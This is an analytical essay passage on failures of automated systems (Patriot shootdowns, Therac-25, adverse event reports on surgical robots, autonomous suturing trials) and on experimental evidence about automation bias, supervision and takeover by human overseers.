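In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. These systems have many parts that can interact in ways nobody anticipated, and they leave little time to intervene once something goes wrong. The Tornado shooting fits this description well. The crew probably wouldn't have fired if the identification equipment had worked, the codes had arrived or the aircraft had taken another route. On Perrow's view, extra guardrails may not help, because each adds a part that can interact with the rest. The F/A-18 shooting is good evidence for this, since the standby rule helped to cause it.

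Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which operate dangerous technology with very few accidents, cite air traffic control and aircraft carriers as examples. People there train constantly, report near misses, and can stop an operation regardless of rank. The Navy's criticisms of the Gettysburg largely describe the absence of these habits. The accident happened in a carrier group, which is awkward for the theory, but one badly prepared cruiser doesn't show that the habits don't work.

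A third explanation is the way organisations buy and develop software. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that military users often get too little say while a system can still be changed, so developers don't learn how people will really use it until it is in service. This accounts for the Army's assumption about how long crews ran their Patriots. It also fits the repair of the Therac-25. At a meeting in March 1987, hospitals, regulators and AECL agreed on a list of changes in one day, after months of exchanges between AECL and the FDA. But better software purchasing would not have prevented the late delivery of the Tornado battery's communications equipment.

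These explanations overlap, and a single accident can fit all three. They differ most on whether to add more guardrails. The cases suggest that the type of guardrail matters more than the number. The Therac-20's protective circuit did one thing, needed no cooperation from the operator and didn't change how anything else worked. The standby rule depended on everyone remembering which mode the launchers were in. Perrow's warning therefore applies much more strongly to procedures layered on top of complicated automation than to a simple circuit that cuts off a beam. However, such a circuit can only detect a simple condition like too much radiation, and can't distinguish an F/A-18 from a missile.

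Leveson and Turner argue against explanations that stop at the faulty line of code. They warn that "there will always be another bug", and another bug did cause the Yakima accident, nine months after AECL had found the fault behind the Tyler deaths. Formal proof might have caught the race condition or the counter error, but only if someone had thought to require that the turntable always match the beam.

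### What a handful of disasters can't show about rates

How rare the Patriot's 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft seem depends on what they are measured against. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted them as 2 of the system's 11 engagements (18%) and called that rate unacceptable. Measured against 41,000 coalition flights, they were about 1 in 20,000. The Defense Science Board noted that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation would be lower still. A pilot might care most about the risk per flight, but an officer deciding whether to trust an alarm needs to know how many alarms are false.

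Two events also leave the error rate very uncertain, even with the right denominator. If each engagement had an independent chance of being a mistake, 2 mistakes in 11 engagements would be consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 52%, at 95% confidence. For flights, the range is about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. The engagements weren't independent, though, because commanders changed the procedures between the two shootings.

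The known accidents are probably an undercount. Hospital staff in Yakima recorded a burn from December 1985 as "cause unknown" after ruling out the patient's heating pad, and recognised it as an overdose only when a second patient was injured. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but nobody can now establish how many there were. Wrongful engagements of people other than allied aircrew are also more likely to go unnoticed.

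Investigators start from an accident and work backwards, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Testing whether a warning like Hawley's was a good predictor would require counting similar warnings about systems that never failed, which the inquiries don't do. They also don't show how many people the systems saved. In 2003, the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. There is no way to know how many missiles manual crews would have missed, or how many friendly aircraft they would have shot down.

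The Therac-25 and Patriot accidents involved conventional software, and investigators could trace its errors to a line of code or a rule. If a learned model had mistaken the Tornado for a missile, investigators would probably have had to test it on many similar inputs to learn when it would repeat the mistake.

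## What reports and trials of surgical robots show

Investigators have studied only a few accidents closely. Surgical robots, unlike weapons, also have a public record of tens of thousands of smaller problems, in the adverse event reports that manufacturers and hospitals must send to the FDA. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, and most are a few paragraphs long.

### Fourteen years of reports

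For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues collected the MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They wrote software to extract information from the written accounts and checked its results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years, or roughly 165 for every report.

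Only five of the death reports described a malfunction, so the 144 deaths cannot all be attributed to the robots. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports filed by the end of 2012 and found that the people who filed them attributed half of the deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery, 12% to the patient's health and 7% to mistakes by staff, such as accidentally cutting an artery. The remaining 31% gave too little information to tell. Malfunctions were much more common in injury reports, appearing in 62% of 410 reports from the same period.

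| Malfunction | Reports | Injury reports | Death reports | Team switched to another technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or a damaged tip cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instrument moved without a command, or didn't work | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System error | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |
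| Other, such as damaged cables | 5,092 | 55 | 1 | 62 |

(Some reports fall into more than one row.)

Most of these failures are mundane. An instrument that arcs can burn tissue beside where the surgeon is working, and no software boundary would prevent that. The third row, which sounds the most alarming, combines instruments that moved by themselves with instruments that the robot failed to recognise, so it can't show how often a da Vinci arm moved on its own.

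The system errors mostly came from guardrails working as intended. The robot detected a fault it couldn't correct and stopped, and the team had to restart it or finish without it. System errors and video problems together made up 7% of reports but 59% of the switches to another technique. Stopping was usually a tolerable safe state because a surgeon was present who could finish the operation by hand. A hospital where nobody had kept up that skill would not have this fallback.

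In one chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an unrecoverable error. The team had too little training in handling such errors, and the surgeon moved the camera by hand instead of abandoning the robotic procedure. The operation ran very long, the gas that held the patient's chest open leaked away, and the patient was injured. The faulty part, the training and the surgeon's decision may all have contributed, but the person filling in the incident report can easily record just one of them.

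The death rate was about nine times as high in heart, chest, head and neck operations as in the more common gynaecological, urological and general ones (52 versus 5.7 per 100,000 operations). This doesn't show that the robot performs worse in the heart, chest, head and neck operations, because they are harder and take place near large blood vessels. Alemzadeh and colleagues also warn against using the database to compare robotic surgery with other surgery.

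### The newest comparable count

A decade later, there were far more operations and reports. Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, counted 66,651 MAUDE reports between January 2015 and June 2025, against an estimated 15.9 million operations. That is 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths.

The earlier figures work out at about 80 injuries and 8 deaths per 100,000 operations. The later rates are lower, which may mean robotic surgery has become safer, but the two studies counted different operations. Alemzadeh and colleagues used American operations, while 15.9 million is roughly the sum of Intuitive's worldwide totals. If foreign hospitals report fewer of their problems to the FDA, including their operations lowers the rate even if safety hasn't improved.

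Hsieh and Huang also compared da Vinci models. Reported injuries were 30 times as frequent with the SP, which works through a single incision, as with the X and Xi, which use several. Reported deaths were six times as frequent. These gaps may not reflect a real difference in safety, because surgeons may use the SP for different operations and newer equipment can attract closer reporting. Hsieh and Huang call for registries in which hospitals record every operation, whether or not anything went wrong. Such records could show whether the SP is in fact less safe.

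Published hospital studies, in which the number of operations is known, suggest that the FDA receives reports of only some malfunctions. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that malfunctions affected an average of 3% of operations in such studies, against 0.46% in MAUDE. That would mean the FDA received about one report for every six or seven malfunctions. A more recent review, *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025), pooled hospital studies and found that malfunctions forced a switch to another technique in 90 of every 100,000 operations. Hsieh and Huang's figure from MAUDE is 22 per 100,000.

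In the pooled results, the robot malfunctioned in 0.1% of operations and its instruments in 0.4%, and malfunctions injured about 1 patient in 10,000. These rates are reassuring, but hospitals that publish their results may be better than average. The rates are also so far below the earlier 3% that the studies may have counted different things as malfunctions.

Joint-replacement robots have a different mix of problems. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 problems in FDA reports from 2017 to 2021, of which 56% were hardware failures during the operation. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* found that 42% of Australian reports on the Mako arm concerned usability and human factors. It also found six failures of protective measures, the category closest to guardrails,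 and five involved the NAVIO/Cori product line. That is worth investigating, but five reports could result from weaker guardrails, heavier use of those robots or more thorough reporting by one hospital.

### TruDi: more reports after AI was added

The TruDi Navigation System shows an ear, nose and throat surgeon where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's sinuses, which lie close to the brain and the carotid arteries. It doesn't move any instruments, but if the display is wrong by a few millimetres, even a skilled surgeon can push through the wrong wall of bone.

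Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026) says the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury during the roughly three years TruDi was on the market without AI. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of those injuries allegedly happened because TruDi showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

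Both stroke patients are suing. One argues that the product was "arguably safer" before the AI was added, and the other claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters couldn't verify the claims, and a court order keeps much of the evidence sealed.

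Eight reports in three years is 2.7 a year, and 100 in four years is 25, so reports became about nine times as frequent. The number of reports in a year is the product of three things:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported

Reports alone can't show whether TruDi became more dangerous, because nobody has published the number of TruDi operations or the share of problems that staff report. Suppose 2,700 operations a year each had a 1 in 100 chance of a problem, and staff reported a tenth of the problems. The FDA would get an average of 2.7 reports a year. If the number of operations and the share of problems reported both tripled, it would get about 24 a year, even though the device was no more dangerous. If neither had changed, the same increase in reports would mean the device had become nine times as dangerous.

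That share can change quickly. Reports on surgical robots rose sharply in 2013, after the main manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables and the press began covering the subject. Lawsuits also increase the number of reports, and the FDA sometimes gets several reports of one incident.

Even a proven rise in injuries wouldn't show that the AI caused it. Acclarent described the AI as software that identifies parts of the anatomy and finds the shortest valid path between two points. A different component may locate the tip of the instrument. If so, an error in locating the tip could be unrelated to the AI, or the update that added the AI could have disrupted that component. The same surgeon also performed both of the operations that led to strokes, which makes it harder to separate a device fault from other explanations. To determine the cause, investigators would need the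 recorded position of the instrument in each operation, the software version, and scans showing where the injury was. They would also need the number of operations before and after the update to determine whether the injury rate had risen.

The reports still give good reason to investigate, which is their purpose, but it is less clear whether anyone at the FDA has time to do so. Current and former staff told Reuters that an FDA unit that assessed AI devices lost about 15 of its roughly 40 people in early 2025. A health department spokesman said the FDA continues to recruit people with these skills.

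### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is firmer evidence than an adverse event report because the company or the FDA has decided that something needs correcting, though the device may stay on the market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls across 60 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

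Some of that 43% is an artefact of timing. The study ended in November 2024, so a device cleared in January 2024 could only have had an early recall by then. Lee, Kramer and colleagues allow for this when they estimate that 3.4% of devices have a recall in their first year, a further 3.1% in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two after that. The risk per year is therefore still about twice as high in the first year as in the second and third. The total of 182 overstates the number of separate faults, since a fault that affected several devices was counted several times.

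Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Of those without a clinical study, 7.8% had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But once they adjusted for other differences between devices, the link became weak and uncertain. Companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

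They found that 12% of devices that combined software with hardware, as all surgical robots do, had been recalled, compared with 2% of standalone software. But three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, where a doctor usually sees a wrong output before it affects the patient, so neither study provides much evidence about AI that moves surgical instruments.

### How autonomous the cleared robots are

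Few surgical robots on the market do much by themselves. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues searched almost 38,000 FDA records and found 49 surgical robots cleared, or cleared for new capabilities, between 2015 and 2023. The lowest level on their scale is level 1, which includes remote-controlled robots such as da Vinci.

| Level | Robots | With clinical data |
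|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | 42 | 13 |
| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. The FDA's documents mentioned machine learning for only two of the 49 robots. The makers of three others advertised AI or machine learning features that the FDA summaries did not mention. If those features affect how the robots move, the public record doesn't show what evidence the FDA saw for them.

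Lee, Baker and colleagues put TSolution One, the successor to ROBODOC, at level 3 because its software proposes a plan for each patient. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on the future of operating rooms, puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine removes the tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. Level 4 seems too high, since a machine that carries out an approved plan decides little during the operation. But the article is right that for decades machines have cut patients' tissue without a surgeon holding the tool.

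### Programmed robots in patients

One early human trial shows that a surgical robot can do its task well while the patient does worse. In 2003, Matthias Honl and colleagues reported on 154 patients who had hip replacements either by hand or with ROBODOC. Patients' legs differed in length by an average of 2 mm after robotic surgery and nearly 10 mm after manual surgery. But the hip later dislocated in 11 of the 61 patients whose operation the robot completed, against 3 of 80 in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of dislocation or a bad limp, and in all eight the surgeons found a torn tendon in a muscle that steadies the hip. Making room for the robot's cutter most likely damaged the muscle, which a boundary around the planned cavity would not have detected.

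The robot also failed during 13 of 74 attempts (18%), and the surgeon finished by hand. The 61 patients do not include these 13.

AquaBeam, a later level 2 robot, did better. It removes excess prostate tissue with a jet of water, following a map that the surgeon draws on an ultrasound image. In a randomised trial of 181 men, published in 2018, complications that counted towards the main safety measure affected 26% of men after the robotic treatment and 42% after standard surgery. The difference was largely because fewer men lost the ability to ejaculate after the robotic treatment. The jet uses no heat, so it doesn't seal the vessels it cuts, and the surgeon has to control the bleeding.

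In both cases the plan existed before cutting began. Planning ahead is much easier with bone, which keeps its shape, and with a prostate, which stays roughly in place, than with bowel.

### STAR: bowel in living pigs

STAR, a research robot built by Johns Hopkins University and its partners, attempted the job of the suturing robot in the earlier examples. Hamed Saeidi and colleagues described the keyhole version in *Science Robotics* in January 2022. Surgeons prepared the two ends of a pig's small bowel and put fluorescent markers on the tissue. A three-dimensional camera measured the bowel's shape, and the software tracked the animal's breathing so the robot could place each stitch when the tissue was nearly still. The robot generated stitching plans, and a human operator chose one. If the bowel changed shape too much, the robot could signal that a new plan was needed.

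Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR on synthetic bowel with expert surgeons using either hand-held keyhole instruments or a da Vinci. STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than either group. It then joined the bowels of four pigs, which the team kept alive for a week to see how the joins healed. According to Johns Hopkins, the results were significantly better than those of surgeons doing the same procedure.

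The operator watched each stitch STAR made and could correct the needle's position, and the team counted those corrections as one measure of quality. The experiment shows that a machine can sew moving soft tissue at least as evenly as a surgeon when people prepare the tissue and watch the work. Four animals are too few to show how often such joins leak, and a week is too short to catch every leak.

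### SRT-H: gallbladders outside the body

SRT-H learned its movements from recordings of people instead of following stitching rules written by engineers. Ji Woong Kim and colleagues published the results in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. The robot worked on gallbladders removed from dead pigs with the liver attached. It had to grasp the gallbladder, then clip and cut the duct that drains it and the artery that feeds it. The duct and artery each needed three clips and a cut, and the robot had to withdraw after each of these, which made 17 steps including the grasp.

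Two learned models control the robot. The upper one takes in camera images and outputs instructions in plain language, such as to clip the left tube. The lower one turns each instruction into arm movements. When something goes wrong, the upper model can output a correction instead, such as to move one arm a little to the side. Its training data included examples of such recoveries. Because the instructions are in plain language, a person can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

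SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders with no human corrections, although people changed its instruments when needed. It was slower than a surgeon and made mistakes, such as failing to grab a tube on the first try, and it corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. These corrections are the most impressive result, because earlier robots that learned by imitation tended to get stuck in situations they hadn't trained on. But trying again can't fix some surgical errors, such as cutting the wrong duct.

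News coverage sometimes overstated the experiment. TSN's Ukrainian story *Повстання машин в операційній* said SRT-H had removed gallbladders from pigs with 100% accuracy. The robot didn't operate on a live pig or cut the gallbladder away from the liver, and "100%" referred to eight completed tasks.

### What eight out of eight allows

The formula behind the 3/p rule gives the highest failure rate that fits SRT-H's perfect record at 95% confidence:

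(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Eight successes in eight attempts are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. For four successes in four pigs, the upper limit is 53%. To bring the limit below 1%, the team would need 299 gallbladder operations in a row without a failure.

Counting individual corrections instead of whole operations doesn't give a tighter limit on SRT-H's failure rate per operation. SRT-H made roughly 48 corrections and all of them worked, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate for a single correction to about 6%. But an operation with six corrections, each with a 6% chance of failing, has a 31% chance that at least one fails. The calculation also assumes that the corrections were independent, and several on the same slippery gallbladder probably weren't.

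SRT-H's true failure rate could be well below 31%. Eight successes make a rate of 5% far more believable than one of 50%, and they are a good result for a first demonstration, but they can't support a claim about safety. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder operations, and a robot would need about 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury to show that it was no worse.

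### What the trials left out

The SRT-H experiment didn't test the conditions that usually lead to bile duct injury. The injury usually happens when inflammation or scarring hides the anatomy and the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the smaller one that should be cut. SRT-H began with both tubes exposed, after people had done the part of the operation in which this mistake tends to arise. The gallbladders came from pigs, presumably healthy ones, whereas patients have the operation because theirs are diseased. The robot coped with ordinary variation among the eight gallbladders, but a duct in the wrong place or an unexpected second artery would be a harder test.

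SRT-H was tested on dead tissue, which doesn't bleed. In some tests, the team added blood-coloured dye to change how the tissue looked, and the robot still worked. Dye makes the image harder to interpret, but it doesn't keep flowing as blood does from a live artery. If a clip slips off such an artery, blood can cover the lens in seconds, and the robot has to find a vessel it can no longer see while the patient's blood pressure falls. STAR did operate on living tissue with a blood supply, but its task was to join bowel that surgeons had already prepared, not to control a haemorrhage.

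Neither team staged an emergency, such as a patient starting to wake, a cardiac arrest, or a power cut with the needle halfway through the bowel. Researchers could cause some emergencies on purpose. For example, they could nick a vessel in an anaesthetised pig at a moment the robot's operators didn't choose, then measure how much blood the animal lost before the robot or a surgeon stopped the bleeding. Thirty such tests without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%, but they would be better evidence about the risk of death than hundreds of gallbladder operations without an emergency.

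The evidence from patients still comes from remote-controlled and programmed robots. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of AI in chest-cancer surgery, notes a lack of clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. Some laboratory work from 2026 deals with much smaller parts of surgery. *Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation* (2026) is about locating surgical thread, which a robot must track to tell whether a stitch is tight. It cites another 2026 paper on picking up a needle by pulling on its attached thread.

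## What experiments show about human supervisors

An operator watched every stitch that STAR made and could correct it. Regulators and armed forces rely on people to watch and correct machines in use, but the safety this adds depends on the person's task. With the suturing robot, a surgeon approves the plan, watches with a foot on the stop pedal, and finishes by hand if the robot stops. An officer in a missile battery might consent to each shot, abort shots the battery starts by itself, or take manual control when the software fails. Of these tasks, most of the experiments study approval.

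### Approving each action

Radiology has some of the clearest experiments because researchers can give doctors wrong advice about old images without harming anyone. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

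| Radiologists | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Dratsch and colleagues don't describe any readings made without advice, so the table can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

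*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without it. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience therefore protected readers fully in this experiment but only partly in the mammography one, though 30 readings per group is a small sample.

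Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to air defence. The 9,000 participants, adults from nine countries, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of switching. The chance was 25% for people who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew the most.

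Some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so switching isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence about who defers to AI than about how many errors deference causes.

The strongest new study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measures errors directly. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer against the picture, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of the rounds with wrong advice, compared with 18.2%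 for the civilians. Both figures appear to include rounds in which the first answer was already wrong, so people who started out right probably switched more often than this.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped the cadets, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the civilians, and they took the test three years later. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but the two groups may differ in other ways too. A person's background in AI also didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI made the difference. The cadets did pay more attention to evidence about the adviser. They switched almost twice as often when told it had been extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested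 advisers.

People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report this in about 45% of the easier rounds for both groups, but their figure seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice, so it greatly overstates how often people reject correct advice. They also give the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. By their account, its combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

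### Watching, with a veto

Watching for rare errors is harder than judging a case someone has put in front of you. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines. He had servicemen watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face and press a key whenever it made an occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in the second.

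Supervisors can become worse at catching a machine's errors when the machine is consistently reliable. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, students handled two flying tasks by hand while an automated system looked for engine faults. The students caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when monitoring was their only task. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which several studies found that people made more errors when the automation was consistently accurate. A surgeon who has watched a suturing robot place 500 good stitches may therefore be less likely to catch the next bad one than a surgeon who saw the robot fail that morning.

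Supervising a machine can also take more mental effort than it appears to. UNIDIR points to aerospace research in which automation sometimes increased operators' workload because they had to work out what the machine was doing before stepping in. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites interviews with 103 Tesla users that describe a similar problem. Drivers relied on the car too much and intervened late, partly because they couldn't see how it was making decisions, though interviews can't show how often this happened. The paper also cites a warning that people who work around a machine's faults without reporting them can hide those faults from its manufacturer. For example, a surgeon who corrects the needle's position at every tenth stitch may protect the patient but leave no record of the robot's error.

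Surgeons operating remote-controlled robots can become so immersed in the console that they lose track of the patient and the team, according to the review *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*. Bedside staff can disengage too, because the surgeon controls more of the instruments and leaves them less to do, but if they stay alert they can notice what the surgeon misses. An autonomous robot would also leave the surgeon with less to do, so hospitals might have to explicitly assign someone at the bedside to check its work.

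### Taking over

Pressing a stop pedal takes one movement, but taking over a task requires the person to understand what is going on. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took back control of an automated car when prompted, in non-emergency conditions. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

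Some surgical failures would give less warning than that. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) describes tests of a monitor on simulated failures in laboratory tasks. On average, the monitor gave 14.4 seconds' warning before the robot failed to drop a block at the right time and place, but only 1.7 seconds before a failure caused by a sudden jump. On its strictest setting, it caught all ten failures caused by jumps but raised false alarms in seven of ten runs without a failure. A looser setting raised no false alarms in those runs but missed all ten failures. A surgeon whose foot is already on the pedal could probably stop the robot within 1.7 seconds, but couldn't take over the stitch.

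Studies of automated surgical tasks rarely assess how well surgeons take over from the machine, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022). *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* did test takeovers using a da Vinci console, but its 15 participants were licensed drivers controlling a simulated car. A more useful test would stop a suturing robot while an artificial vessel was bleeding and measure how long the surgeon took to control the bleeding.

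### Loss of skill

A person who takes over also has to be able to do the task. In August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish medical centres, some before the centres began using AI to help find growths and some after, according to The Decoder. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. If the AI caused the whole fall, then in about 1 of every 17 patients the doctors missed adenomas where they would have found them before.

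The study didn't compare the doctors with colleagues who had never used AI, so a busier schedule or a change in patients might explain some of the difference. It also covered only one AI system. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the results surprised Romańczyk, who guessed that over-reliance was part of the cause. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results reassuring. AI may therefore teach some doctors what to look for and make others less watchful.

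The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* notes that numerous trials have shown endoscopists detect more growths with AI assistance. Loss of skill would harm patients mainly when the system was unavailable. A surgical robot could stop because of something it can't handle, and a surgeon who has let it sew the last 300 bowels would then have to sew an unusually difficult one by hand. The Polish results concern spotting growths, though, and suturing skill may fade faster or slower.

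### What a supervisor adds

Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them (1%) wrong. A supervisor who would catch 90% of errors when working alone leaves 100, an error rate of 0.1%. If the same person relies on the machine and catches only 50%, 500 errors remain, an error rate of 0.5%. That is five times as many errors, but half as many as with no supervisor.

Supervisors also overrule correct decisions. If the machine errs at rate e, the supervisor catches a share c of its errors, and wrongly overrules a share w of its correct decisions, then

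final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

This assumes that the supervisor fixes every error they catch and that every wrong override causes a new error.

| Supervisor | Machine errors missed | Correct decisions overruled | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00% |
| Catches 90%, never overrules wrongly | 100 | 0 | 0.10% |
| Catches 50%, never overrules wrongly | 500 | 0 | 0.50% |
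| Catches 90%, wrongly overrules 1% | 100 | 990 | 1.09% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly overrules 0.2% | 500 | 198 | 0.70% |

The supervisor in the fourth row catches nearly every error but overrules so many correct decisions that the total number of errors is higher than the machine would make alone. Someone who catches 90% of errors reduces the total only if they overrule fewer than about 1 in 110 correct decisions. A better machine is harder for a person to improve on. If the machine made only one error in 1,000 decisions, the same supervisor would have to overrule fewer than about 1 in 1,110 correct ones.

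However, counting all errors equally is often wrong. Stopping a good stitch may delay the operation by a minute, while missing a bad one can kill the patient, so a supervising surgeon who overrules 1% of good stitches could be well worth having. For an air-defense battery under missile attack, the two errors are closer in severity, because wrongly blocking a shot can also kill people.

Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that a person who only approves a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure", and that the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight. The arithmetic only partly supports the first claim, since even the inattentive supervisor above halves the number of errors. The second is true if people relax other guardrails because they overestimate the supervisor. Suppose designers accept a machine that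 errs 3% of the time because they expect the supervisor to catch 90% of errors, leaving a final rate of 0.3%. If the supervisor catches only 50%, the final rate is 1.5%, which is worse than leaving the 1% machine unsupervised.

### Designs that improve supervision

A machine that requests help can reduce the burden of constant watching. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a research robot that estimates its own uncertainty while handling soft tissue and uses the estimate to decide when to hand control to a person. This method can't catch silent failures, in which the robot makes an error while its estimated uncertainty is low. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a user study of remote robots, concludes that people need to be able to step in on their own initiative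 as well as respond to requests for help.

A second machine can also trigger a call to a person. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) compared two image-recognition models and sent an image to a person whenever the models' top answers differed, which happened for 23.3% of images. The main model's error rate, counting an answer as right if it was among the model's five best guesses, fell from 8.0% to 2.8%. Checking the same number of images at random would have reduced it only to 6.2%. But these figures assume that the person was always right. If the person corrected only half of the errors they saw, the rate would be about 5.4%. In nearly four in five of the calls, the right answer was already among the main model's five best guesses, and a surgeon who got that many false alarms might start to ignore them.

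Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such "cognitive forcing" reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simply explaining the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a hospital that chose software based on surgeons' preferences might choose a less effective one. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also answered first, and some of them still switched to wrong answers, so the method doesn't eliminate the problem. A surgeon has time to mark where the next stitch should go before seeing the robot's proposal, but an officer facing a dozen missiles doesn't have time to classify each one before seeing the system's answer.

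Showing supervisors machine failures during training also helps. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who had seen an automated aid make wrong diagnoses during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned that it could fail. Some people in both groups still followed a wrong diagnosis.

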